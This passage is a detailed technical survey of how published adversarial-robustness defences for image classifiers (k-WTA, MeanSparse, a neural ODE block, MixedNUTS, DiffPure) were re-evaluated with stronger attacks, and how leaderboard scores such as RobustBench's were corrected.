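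The score moves by 0.08 with ReLU but drops by 2.58 with k-WTA, because the third value replaces the second among the winners. The two values are practically equal when they swap. If $x^*$ is their common value and $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights of the old and new winner, the score jumps by $(W_j - W_i)\,x^*$, which here is about $(-3-2)\times 0.51 = -2.55$. A smaller $k$ makes the jumps larger, because the lowest winner then has a higher value.

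The gradient does not reflect the jump. Before the swap, the third value is switched off, so the derivative of the score with respect to it is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore tries to lower the first two values and misses the much larger effect of raising the third slightly.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights, these swaps lie closer together the wider the layer is, so in a wide network a small change to the image will almost always cause one. Training still works because a small change to the weights causes swaps for only a few training images at a time, and the loss averages over all of them. Their theorems cover where the gradient breaks down, but don't bound the number of adversarial examples.

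### The designers' tests

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, k-WTA seemed to help every network tested. Robust accuracy rose from 43.6% with ReLU to 50.7% with k-WTA for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and from 46.3% to 52.4% for a DenseNet-121. Even without adversarial training, a small MNIST network kept 62.2% robust accuracy with k-WTA at a budget of 0.3, compared with 0% with ReLU.

Xiao and colleagues knew how Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences. They argued that BPDA would fail against k-WTA, because they knew of no smooth stand-in for it and any stand-in's errors would build up from layer to layer. They also looked for the usual symptom of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones. Adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the ResNet-18 left the original with 67.2% accuracy, well above the 50.7% that white-box attacks had left,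 and they took this as a sign against gradient masking.

But this transfer attack was too weak for the comparison to be informative. Tramèr and colleagues point out that different random starting weights can make two networks with the same architecture very different internally, and that adversarial examples then transfer poorly between them. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues did not try any attack that queries the defended model itself. Their gradient attacks also ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Two of them, C&W and DeepFool, minimize the $\ell_2$ size of the change, although the threat model limits its $\ell_\infty$ size.

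### From 52.4% to 7.40%

The model on the leaderboard is the adversarially trained DenseNet-121:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| Best of the designers' attacks | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Auto-PGD and 30 runs of Square Attack | 7.40% |

Xiao and colleagues reported 81.6% clean accuracy for this network, so their released weights may come from a different training run than the one in their paper. A different run could explain a difference of a few points, but not a 34-point drop.

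Most of the drop came from unmodified AutoAttack. Its final attack, the black-box Square Attack, lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had left it above 28%. Square Attack tries a change and checks the new scores, so it can exploit a sudden jump in the scores as easily as a gradual change. Its success still depends on chance, and AutoAttack runs it only once, so Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times, using up to 150,000 queries per image.

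In April 2026 the model ranked 94th of 99, between models with 29.35% and 1.35%, so it would have had the same rank with the higher figure of 18.50%. With 52.4% it would have ranked 71st, ahead of the model by Mądry and colleagues.

### The 0.16% on a different network

Tramèr and colleagues obtained even lower figures for k-WTA on different models, two ResNet-18s that Xiao and colleagues had released. Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1% robust accuracy for the one with ordinary training, and the attack reduced it to 0% at a budget of 8/255. At the same budget, it reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy from about 50% to 0.16%. RobustBench mentions the 0.16% in a note but doesn't use it to rank the DenseNet-121, whose best known robust accuracy remains 7.40%. The same attack might well bring that network close to zero too.

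They describe how they arrived at the attack:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
2. They plotted the true class's lead over the next-highest class while moving a clean image a tiny distance in a random direction, by at most 0.1%. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there for a while and jumped again.
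3. They concluded that each gradient was valid only on its own small plateau. The attack needed the average slope over a much larger region.
4. At each step of the final attack, they made 20,000 noisy copies of the current image, using noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The copies came in pairs, $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. They combined the results into one average direction.
5. They moved the image in that direction and repeated the process for 100 steps.

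Their paper is inconsistent about the fourth step. The text describes a black-box attack that estimates slopes from differences in the loss, which would include the effect of the jumps. The printed formula instead averages the ordinary gradients at the noisy copies, which would capture only the slopes between jumps. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which also tested k-WTA, followed the formula and treated the black-box attack as an untried suggestion. Either way, the attack evaluates the network two million times per image, about 200 times AutoAttack's maximum.

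k-WTA had therefore made adversarial training worse. The same ResNet-18 with ReLUs kept 43.6% under the designers' attacks, and although a stronger attack would lower that figure, adversarially trained networks of this kind don't fall to zero. The likely cause is the eight-step PGD attack that Xiao and colleagues used during training. If PGD could not find good adversarial examples on such a jagged loss surface, the network learned to resist only poor ones. Thermometer encoding had undermined adversarial training in a similar way.

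### AutoAttack's warning

After this case, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved. On 10,000 images, that means more than 20 additional errors, and k-WTA had more than 1,000. The rule automates the 2019 checklist's comparison of white-box and black-box attacks, using a black-box attack that queries the model directly. Other warnings appear when a model breaks one of the leaderboard's three conditions.

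The warning can catch a defence that misleads gradients only if the class scores remain informative enough for Square Attack. Square Attack is also a weaker search than a gradient attack that works properly, so it may find no new adversarial examples even when a better gradient attack would find some. For example, two leaderboard models that use a defence called MeanSparse have no warning, but attacks with BPDA later lowered their scores by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

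The warning also does not correct the score. AutoAttack's figure for k-WTA already included everything Square Attack had found in its single run and was still at least 11 points too high, so someone has to follow up with a longer or better attack.

### Thirteen defences and their designers' attacks

k-WTA was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in their 2020 study. They chose defences from leading conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and one of the thirteen protected speech recognition rather than image classification. They did not choose them at random, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, but they report every defence they selected. The designers of twelve of them replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

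By then, testing had improved a great deal. Almost no designers used adaptive attacks in 2017 and about a third did in 2018, but nearly all of these designers had. Their attacks were still too weak, and Tramèr and colleagues did better using existing techniques. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what their own defence had changed.

Some mistakes came up repeatedly. One was stopping too early, as with k-WTA. Another was handling randomness at the wrong point. Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its original evaluation ran several PGD attacks and averaged the finished adversarial examples, which helped little because none of the attacks had accounted for the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The underlying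 network scored 42.5% with no defence added.

Another defence has a separate detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The loss in its designers' attack was the highest score among the wrong classes. The attack could increase this loss by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. This lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

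A defence based on ensemble diversity shows how much the settings alone can matter. It trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that no small change will fool them all. Its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, using attacks such as PGD with ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
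|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no further difference. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The designers had used many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and failed for the same reason.

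The second example, a defence based on error-correcting codes, had a visible warning sign. It gives each class a string of zeros and ones, trains separate networks to predict the digits, and returns the class whose string is closest to their outputs. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey. The designers cited the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, even though accuracy never reached zero.

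The gradients were numerically unstable because of how the code combined the networks' outputs. It squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, and computed probabilities from the results. Tramèr and colleagues left the squeezing and the extra logarithm out of their attack and used the difference between class scores as the loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes with five random starts and kept any adversarial example that appeared during the attack, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

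Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise evaluators to keep attacks simple, because simple attacks are easier to debug. An evaluator should start with gradient descent on the whole defence, use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success, and add complications only if that fails. One detector rejected images if noise changed the model's prediction too much or if they lay too far from the decision boundary. Its designers had combined four loss terms to attack it, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once. They instead made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% and the detector caught none of the altered images.

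### Can a fixed attack be enough?

From these cases, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can test every defence thoroughly. They offer an informal "no-free-lunch" argument that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of their thirteen defences, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues want designers to concentrate entirely on adaptive attacks and move all other results to an appendix.

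Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, but they worry more about designers who evaluate their own defences badly. The study of thirteen defences supports this concern, since nearly all the failed evaluations had included adaptive attacks. A fixed attack at least gives every defence the same test, whereas the quality of an adaptive attack depends on its designer, who may give up too soon if they want the defence to work.

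The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the no-free-lunch argument covers every possible defence, while Croce and colleagues restrict RobustBench to models on which standard attacks usually work, and use adaptive attacks to correct the scores that AutoAttack gets wrong. This arrangement worked for k-WTA, but it also depended on people. AutoAttack removed most of the error by itself, and the maintainers found most of the rest by rerunning one of its attacks. The 0.16% result on the ResNet-18 required researchers to study the defence and build an attack around its jumps.

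A stronger fixed attack would reduce the work left for people. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* proposes one that lets the image move outside the perturbation budget during the search, then brings it back within the limit. On 105 robust models, it had a higher success rate than AutoAttack and cut forward-pass time by a factor of 38 and backward-pass time by a factor of 16. If such an attack replaced AutoAttack as the standard, the no-free-lunch argument would apply to it too.

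## MeanSparse and the neural ODE: leading entries corrected after listing

The other CIFAR-10 model with a warning on RobustBench contains a neural ODE, a block that solves a differential equation. Kang and colleagues published it in 2021. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, and a further attack lowered that to 64.20%. MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in June 2024, led all four leaderboards by AutoAttack score. Attacks using BPDA then lowered its scores by 2.2 to 3.2 points.

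Both methods add a component to a network that has already been adversarially trained. The original network is also on the leaderboard, so comparing the two scores shows how much robustness the component adds. k-WTA networks were trained from scratch, so they had no such baseline. Under AutoAttack, both components seemed to improve on the original network, but after the corrections, every modified network scored lower than its original.

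### A block that solves a differential equation

Kang and colleagues started from a WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and co-authors. A network like this turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer turns the features into class scores. The neural ODE block sits between the two. It treats the features $z$ as a position and moves that position for a fixed time $T$ according to

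$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z),$$

where $f$ is a small trained network. A numerical solver follows the motion in many short steps, and the final layer classifies the end position.

Training $f$ is meant to place the features of clean images near stable equilibria, which are resting points that attract everything nearby. If an attack shifts the features slightly, they should move back toward the same resting point, so the input to the final layer should barely change.

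A block with a single feature shows what can go wrong. The feature moves according to $f(z) = z - z^3$ for $T = 5$, with stable resting points at 1 ("cat") and −1 ("dog"). The label depends on the sign of the feature's end position.

| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.83 | −0.83 |

An attacker who moves the feature from 0.5 to 0.4 has covered a fifth of the distance to the boundary, but the end position changes by only 0.00005. The slope at 0.5 is about 2,750 times smaller than it would be without the block. But the label still flips at zero, as it would without the block, so the block adds no robustness.

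PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not stop it by itself. But if the gradient is smaller than the solver's errors, its sign may be wrong. Some implementations make this worse by running the solver backwards in time to compute the gradient. The backward run pushes apart points that the forward run pulled together, so small errors grow.

The real block works on many features at once and can change labels. Clean accuracy rose from 92.23% to 93.73% when Kang and colleagues added it. But it can mislead an attack in the same way as the toy block, and an attacker can simply get round it by attacking the network without the block. According to RobustBench, the lower score comes from combining AutoAttack with a transfer attack, which ran Auto-PGD on Rebuffi and co-authors' original network and tried the resulting images on the neural ODE. These images fooled the neural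 ODE in 708 cases where AutoAttack had failed.

The original network is closely related to its target, unlike the separately trained copy used in the transfer attack on k-WTA, so an image that pushes the features far enough towards the wrong class is likely to fool both the original and the target. But the attack is still fairly crude because it doesn't use the block during the search, and a better attack could well bring accuracy below 64.20%.

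A smooth add-on can mask gradients even without a solver. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small convolutional network in front of a frozen classifier and trained the combination for an epoch or less at a low learning rate. The combined model kept the classifier's accuracy and became unusually resistant to Auto-PGD and FAB. They traced this resistance to gradient masking, although the whole model was differentiable.

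### A filter for small deviations

MeanSparse needs no further training. Its designers measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature over the training images, then insert an operator next to the network's activation functions:

$$\phi(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

MeanSparse replaces values close to a feature's mean with the mean itself and leaves other values unchanged. Its designers choose $\alpha$ small enough that clean accuracy barely drops. They argue that small variations around the mean contribute little to correct classification but can be exploited by an attacker, so removing them should weaken attacks more than it reduces accuracy.

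If an attack can only move a feature within the band, the operator erases the attack's effect, but it also erases the gradient there. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.40, the band extends 0.10 on either side, and the image gives the feature a value of 0.43. The operator returns 0.40, as it would at 0.45 or 0.49, but at 0.51 it returns 0.51. An attacker who follows the true gradient sees a slope of zero at 0.43 and has no reason to raise this feature, even if raising it to 0.51 would flip the label.

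Features outside the band keep their gradients, so the network still has a usable gradient. This satisfies RobustBench's first condition and lets AutoAttack succeed on most of the images it should. The attack loses only the part of the gradient that passes through the erased features. BPDA restores that part, with the identity function as the natural substitute for the erasing step when computing gradients. The corrected scores on RobustBench come from both versions of Auto-PGD, run with BPDA.

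### Gains that became losses

The table compares each modified network with its original. The original networks and corrected scores come from the leaderboards and the README by Croce and colleagues. Bunzel took the AutoAttack scores for the $\ell_2$ and ImageNet models from RobustBench. The last two columns give the difference from the original network in percentage points.

| Added component and original network | Leaderboard | Original | AutoAttack | Best known | Apparent gain | After correction |
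|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 | +4.72 | −2.36 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.97 | 87.28 | 84.33 | +2.31 | −0.64 |
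| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.12 | −0.41 |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 | +2.56 | −0.64 |
| MeanSparse, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 58.48 | – | 58.22 | – | −0.26 |

Most of the losses are well under a point, so they could be an accident of which photographs are in the test set. Both networks in a row face the same images, which calls for a paired test. Let $b$ be the number of images that fool only the modified network and $c$ the number that fool only the original. The modified network then loses $b - c$ images, and McNemar's test compares this with the number of images on which the two disagree:

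$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. RobustBench's records contain only totals, so $b$ and $c$ are unknown, but the totals are enough to show that the losses in two of the rows are significant however the errors are distributed. The neural ODE loses 236 images, and the two networks can disagree on at most 10,000, so $z$ is at least $236/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 2.36$. MeanSparse on the RaWideResNet loses 213 images, so its $z$ is at least 2.13.

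The other losses are significant only if the two networks disagree rarely enough:

| MeanSparse on | Images lost | Significant if the networks disagree on fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 61 | about 970 of 10,000 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 64 | about 1,070 of 10,000 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 41 | about 440 of 10,000 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 32 | about 270 of 5,000 |
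| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 13 | about 44 of 5,000 |

MeanSparse leaves the original weights unchanged, so fewer than 970 disagreements on CIFAR-10 seems quite possible, but as few as 44 on ImageNet seems unlikely. If we treated the two scores as coming from unpaired samples, none of these five losses would be significant. All six MeanSparse results are in the same direction, but several share the same test images, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

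Both numbers in each comparison are also upper bounds, and the modified networks faced attacks that the originals did not. Extra attacks usually fool a network on a few more images even when nothing is wrong with its gradients. For ordinary adversarially trained networks on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, though, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack never lowered a score by more than 0.13 points. The extra attacks could therefore explain part of a 0.4-point loss but hardly a loss of two points.

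The small losses may well be meaningless, and they don't show that MeanSparse harms a network, except perhaps the RaWideResNet. But the corrections remove any evidence that MeanSparse or the neural ODE helps. In each of the six rows with an AutoAttack score, the error in that score was larger than the whole apparent gain.

### Which entries had the warning

AutoAttack flagged the neural ODE with a warning but not MeanSparse, on both RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard. Carlini's website has an older copy of the main leaderboard, which he pasted into a test question for language models. That copy was made before MeanSparse was listed, and only two of its 94 defences, the neural ODE and k-WTA, have the warning.

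The size of the error probably explains the difference. AutoAttack was wrong by 11 points on k-WTA and by 7 on the neural ODE, but only by about 2 to 3 on the MeanSparse models. The warning depends on Square Attack, which can easily miss errors that small. On Carmon and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Square Attack left accuracy about 7 points higher than the full AutoAttack did.

Carlini's copy also shows why the separate column for best known accuracy is useful. The neural ODE has the highest AutoAttack score in the table, 71.28%, but ranks 12th because of the correction. No model published before 2024 has a higher AutoAttack score, so if RobustBench had ranked by AutoAttack alone, a defence that made its network worse would have held first place for more than two years.

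### Who corrected the scores, and when

There is little public information on this case. On 16 August 2024, mrteymoorian (2024), in *[New Model] &lt;Amini2024MeanSparse&gt;* asked RobustBench to list four new MeanSparse models, each as the new top entry on its leaderboard. The account appears to belong to Mohammadreza Teymoorianfard, one of MeanSparse's four designers. The request listed AutoAttack as the evaluation method for every model. Francesco Croce, who uses the name fra31 on GitHub, replied three days later that he would look at the submission in the next few days.

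According to the request, an earlier MeanSparse model, the RaWideResNet, "is currently ranked second" on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. That rank fits its AutoAttack score of 72.08%, but its corrected score of 68.94% puts it seventh, so the correction must have come after 16 August 2024. It was in place by April 2026. The neural ODE was corrected earlier, since Carlini's copy of the leaderboard already includes that correction.

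RobustBench's notes on MeanSparse and the neural ODE list the attack behind each correction, but not who ran it, when, or whether the designers accepted the result. Elsewhere, when a lower score comes from a model's own designers, the notes mark it as "due to the original evaluation". Some notes also credit outsiders, such as MALT on CIFAR-100 for lowering one score by a single image and another by six. The notes for MeanSparse and the neural ODE do neither, which suggests that the maintainers ran these attacks themselves.

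mrteymoorian's figures also raise a question about the AutoAttack column. The clean accuracies he submitted for the four new models differ from the listed ones by 0.02 to 0.06 points, so someone measured them again. The four AutoAttack scores match to the second decimal. Repeated runs of AutoAttack often differ by an image or two, and four exact matches would be a surprising coincidence if the maintainers had repeated the evaluation on models whose clean accuracy came out slightly different. They may have copied the submitted scores and spent their computing time on BPDA instead. That would have been a sensible use of it, but it would mean that the 75.28% is the designers' own measurement. The request to raise the RaWideResNet's score to 72.78% seems to have gone nowhere, as the leaderboard still shows 72.08%.

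In June, Amini and colleagues reported a score of 59.64% on ImageNet, compared with 59.56% for the original network, a gain of four images out of 5,000. By August the claimed score had risen to 62.12%, a gain of 128 images over the original network. The corrected score is 58.92%, which is lower than the June figure.

### MixedNUTS and its designers' own lower score

In 2024, Bai and colleagues published MixedNUTS, which also modifies an existing robust network, but they looked for a weakness in their own evaluation before anyone else did. The method runs an accurate, undefended network alongside an adversarially trained one, without retraining either. It reshapes the class scores with a nonlinear function so that the robust network has more influence where it is confident, then averages the two sets of probabilities.

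Under AutoAttack, the mixture's robust accuracy was 70.08% on CIFAR-10 and 41.91% on CIFAR-100. The designers also attacked it with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, which they too called Adaptive AutoAttack, and reported lower results of 69.71% and 41.80%. RobustBench uses these for its ranking. The CIFAR-10 figure already appears in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard, which dates from when the paper was only a preprint, and nobody has since filed a lower one.

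Bai and colleagues could more easily be strict because they weren't claiming a gain in robustness. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy, about 8 points more than the robust network it builds on, and gives up less than a point of robust accuracy. Losing another 0.11 points to a better attack doesn't undermine that claim. The case for MeanSparse rested entirely on one or two points of robust accuracy, so a slightly better attack was enough to overturn the result. A leaderboard that ranks by robust accuracy alone rewards claims like the one for MeanSparse. It places MixedNUTS third on CIFAR-100, below MeanSparse, although MixedNUTS is far more accurate on clean images and only 0.45 points less robust.

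### Old scores in new work

Copying RobustBench's AutoAttack column reproduces the old ranking. Bunzel did this in July 2026, putting the MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. His paper lists its reliance on AutoAttack as a limitation, but only because robustness to other kinds of change might look different. It doesn't mention that the same leaderboard has lower scores for these models.

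The mistake did little harm here because the paper is about clean accuracy. The neural ODE takes the place of a smaller WideResNet among Bunzel's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models. Their average clean accuracy is 93.65%, and it would be 93.52% with the corrected ranking. His conclusion that robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy holds either way.

The corrected figures are easy to find because the Model Zoo tables in the README by Croce and colleagues list them in the only column for robust accuracy. In Carlini's test question about the best defence of each year, the answer for 2024 is 69.71, the lower of the two MixedNUTS scores.

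The mistake would matter more to someone developing a new defence. A network with a sound score of 74.5% would, as far as anyone has measured, be more robust than anything on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but it would look like a failure compared with 75.28%.

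## Diffusion purification: attacking a defence that cleans the image first

DiffPure puts a large diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier, whereas MeanSparse and the neural ODE modify the inside of a robust network. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend had already tried to clean images with generative models, but Athalye and colleagues had broken or weakened both defences. By 2022, image generators were far better, and Nie, Guo and colleagues argued in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) that diffusion models could make the idea work.

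### How DiffPure classifies an image

1. Mix the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
2. Remove the noise in about 100 small steps. Each step runs the denoising network once and also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

The defence's main setting is the amount of noise it adds. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\alpha$ is about 0.9, so each colour value receives noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, more than five times the attacker's limit. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. But heavy noise also destroys the features that identify the object, so accuracy under attack first rises with the amount of noise and then falls.

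The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier isn't specific to one kind of perturbation. With a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model with that architecture and no extra data. Both figures come from a random subset of 512 test images, which seems to be slightly easier than the full set. Rebuffi and co-authors' WideResNet-70-16 scored 68.56% on the subset and 66.56% on RobustBench.

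DiffPure was not eligible for that leaderboard because its output changes from run to run. Its denoising loop also causes the same problem as the optimization loops that RobustBench excludes, though it is not strictly an optimization. Other researchers therefore had to check its score.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

If step $k$ turns the image $x_k$ into $x_{k+1} = g_k(x_k)$, backpropagation computes

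$$\nabla_{x_k} L = J_k^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_{k+1}} L,$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g_k$. To multiply by $J_k$, the computer needs the values inside the denoising network at step $k$. Ordinary backpropagation keeps these for every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

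BPDA with the identity function avoids the problem, and the designers of several purifiers considered it the strongest practical attack. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy against it. The identity is a poor substitute for the purifier because the attacker never learns how the purifier responds to a change in the image.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It gets the gradient by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction, so it does not have to store the steps. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced it with a surrogate process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They backpropagated through the short version and tested the resulting images on the full defence:

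| Gradient used in the attack | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |

All four rows are for the WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, with PGD running for 200 steps and averaging 20 gradient samples at each step. Even the four-step imitation gave a better attack than the supposedly exact gradient. Lee and Kim found the same fault in an evaluation of Kang and colleagues' neural ODE block. With the adjoint method, the block seemed to raise a network's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. With direct backpropagation, robust accuracy was 49.28%, so the block had made the network less robust, as it did on RobustBench.

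Checkpointing gives the full gradient without shortening the purification process. The computer stores only the image after each step, then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover the values it needs. This takes more computation but much less memory. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%, and Lee and Kim had measured 51.13% on a WideResNet-70-16. *DiffAttack* (2023) also backpropagated through the process in segments.

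Checkpointing works only if the rerun matches the original run. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several mismatches in earlier implementations. Rounding in a popular solver library could give the denoising network slightly different times on the two runs. Some purifiers also use the original image to guide each step, and existing code left out the gradient through that guidance.

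The missing guidance gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the attack used to measure it had no meaningful gradient to follow. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and found that only 25.78% of the images were still classified correctly under attack, even when the defence took a majority vote over many runs.

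### Attacking a random defence

Nie and colleagues handled randomness with EOT, averaging 20 gradients per step. Lee and Kim used the same number but found the choice of attack also mattered. With surrogate gradients, the version of AutoAttack for random defences left 63.60% accuracy, while plain PGD left 46.84%. Plain PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack's PGD for 100, which may explain part of the gap. Random noise in the loss could also easily cause Auto-PGD to halve its step size at the wrong time.

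Averaging over many runs takes a lot of computing time. Lee and Kim estimate that a single evaluation with 30 denoising steps would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics processor. Kassis and colleagues sped this up by purifying many copies in parallel and stopping work on an image once the attack succeeded, which let them use up to 128 samples on CIFAR-10.

Much of DiffPure's apparent robustness came from its randomness. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 39.86%. They saw this as a reason to add more randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that these defences mainly hide effective attack directions and do little to remove the perturbation.

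Kassis and colleagues offer a related explanation for why cleaning fails. The denoiser is also a neural network with exploitable errors, so an attacker with an accurate gradient can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

### One run, ten runs or a vote

Unlike a deterministic model, a random one classifies a given altered image correctly with some probability $p$, so its score depends on how the evaluator turns $p$ into a pass or fail. Most tests of purifiers ran the defence once on each finished adversarial example. An image that DiffPure classifies correctly in 90% of runs will usually pass such a test, but if the runs are independent, an attacker who can submit it ten times will cause at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

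A majority vote has the opposite effect. The defence purifies ten copies and returns the most common label, so a few errors no longer matter:

| Correct in a single run | Correct in all ten runs | Correct in at least six of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 17% |

Over many images, single-run scoring gives a fair estimate of how often one attack attempt fails, so Kassis and colleagues are too harsh in calling it statistically invalid. But it can't distinguish a defence that is always right on half the images from one that is right half the time on every image. Both score about 50% on a single run, but after ten attempts per image the first still scores 50% and the second scores about 0.1%.

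The right measure depends on the threat model. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests understate the risk when an attacker can resubmit an image. They allowed ten attempts, as a login system might before it blocks a user. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer can keep trying. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies changes the defence as well as the score, and a ten-vote majority requires ten purifications per image.

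### DiffPure's score after the re-evaluations

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack and their corrected gradients, for up to 100 steps. The table shows the main results at 8/255:

| Evaluation | WideResNet | Gradient samples | Image counts as robust if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 28-10 | 20 | one run is correct | 70.64% |
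| Lee and Kim | 28-10 | 20 | one run is correct | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | 70-16 | 20 | one run is correct | 51.13% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 70-16 | 10 | all ten runs are correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 70-16 | 10 | the majority vote is correct | 39.45% |

The last two rows have standard errors of about 2.4 and 3.1 points because the sample is small. Stricter scoring probably accounts for much of their further drop from the earlier rows, since Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05%, close to Lee and Kim's figures, with single-run scoring and only ten attack steps. Better gradients also contributed. Under the ten-run rule, accuracy was 36.91% with Wang and colleagues' implementation of the full gradient and 17.19% with the corrected one. Even BPDA was a stronger attack than the uncorrected gradient, reducing accuracy to 32.81%.

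The 17.19% figure also comes from a harsher test than ten attempts would suggest. As Kassis and colleagues describe the rule, the evaluator checks ten runs at each step of the attack and stops at the first error, so an image can go through up to 1,000 runs. A defence that is right 99.9% of the time would make no errors in 1,000 independent runs only 37% of the time. Some of the adversarial examples behind this figure might therefore rarely work a second time. The majority-vote figure is less affected by such chance errors, and it is still far below the scores of good adversarially trained models.

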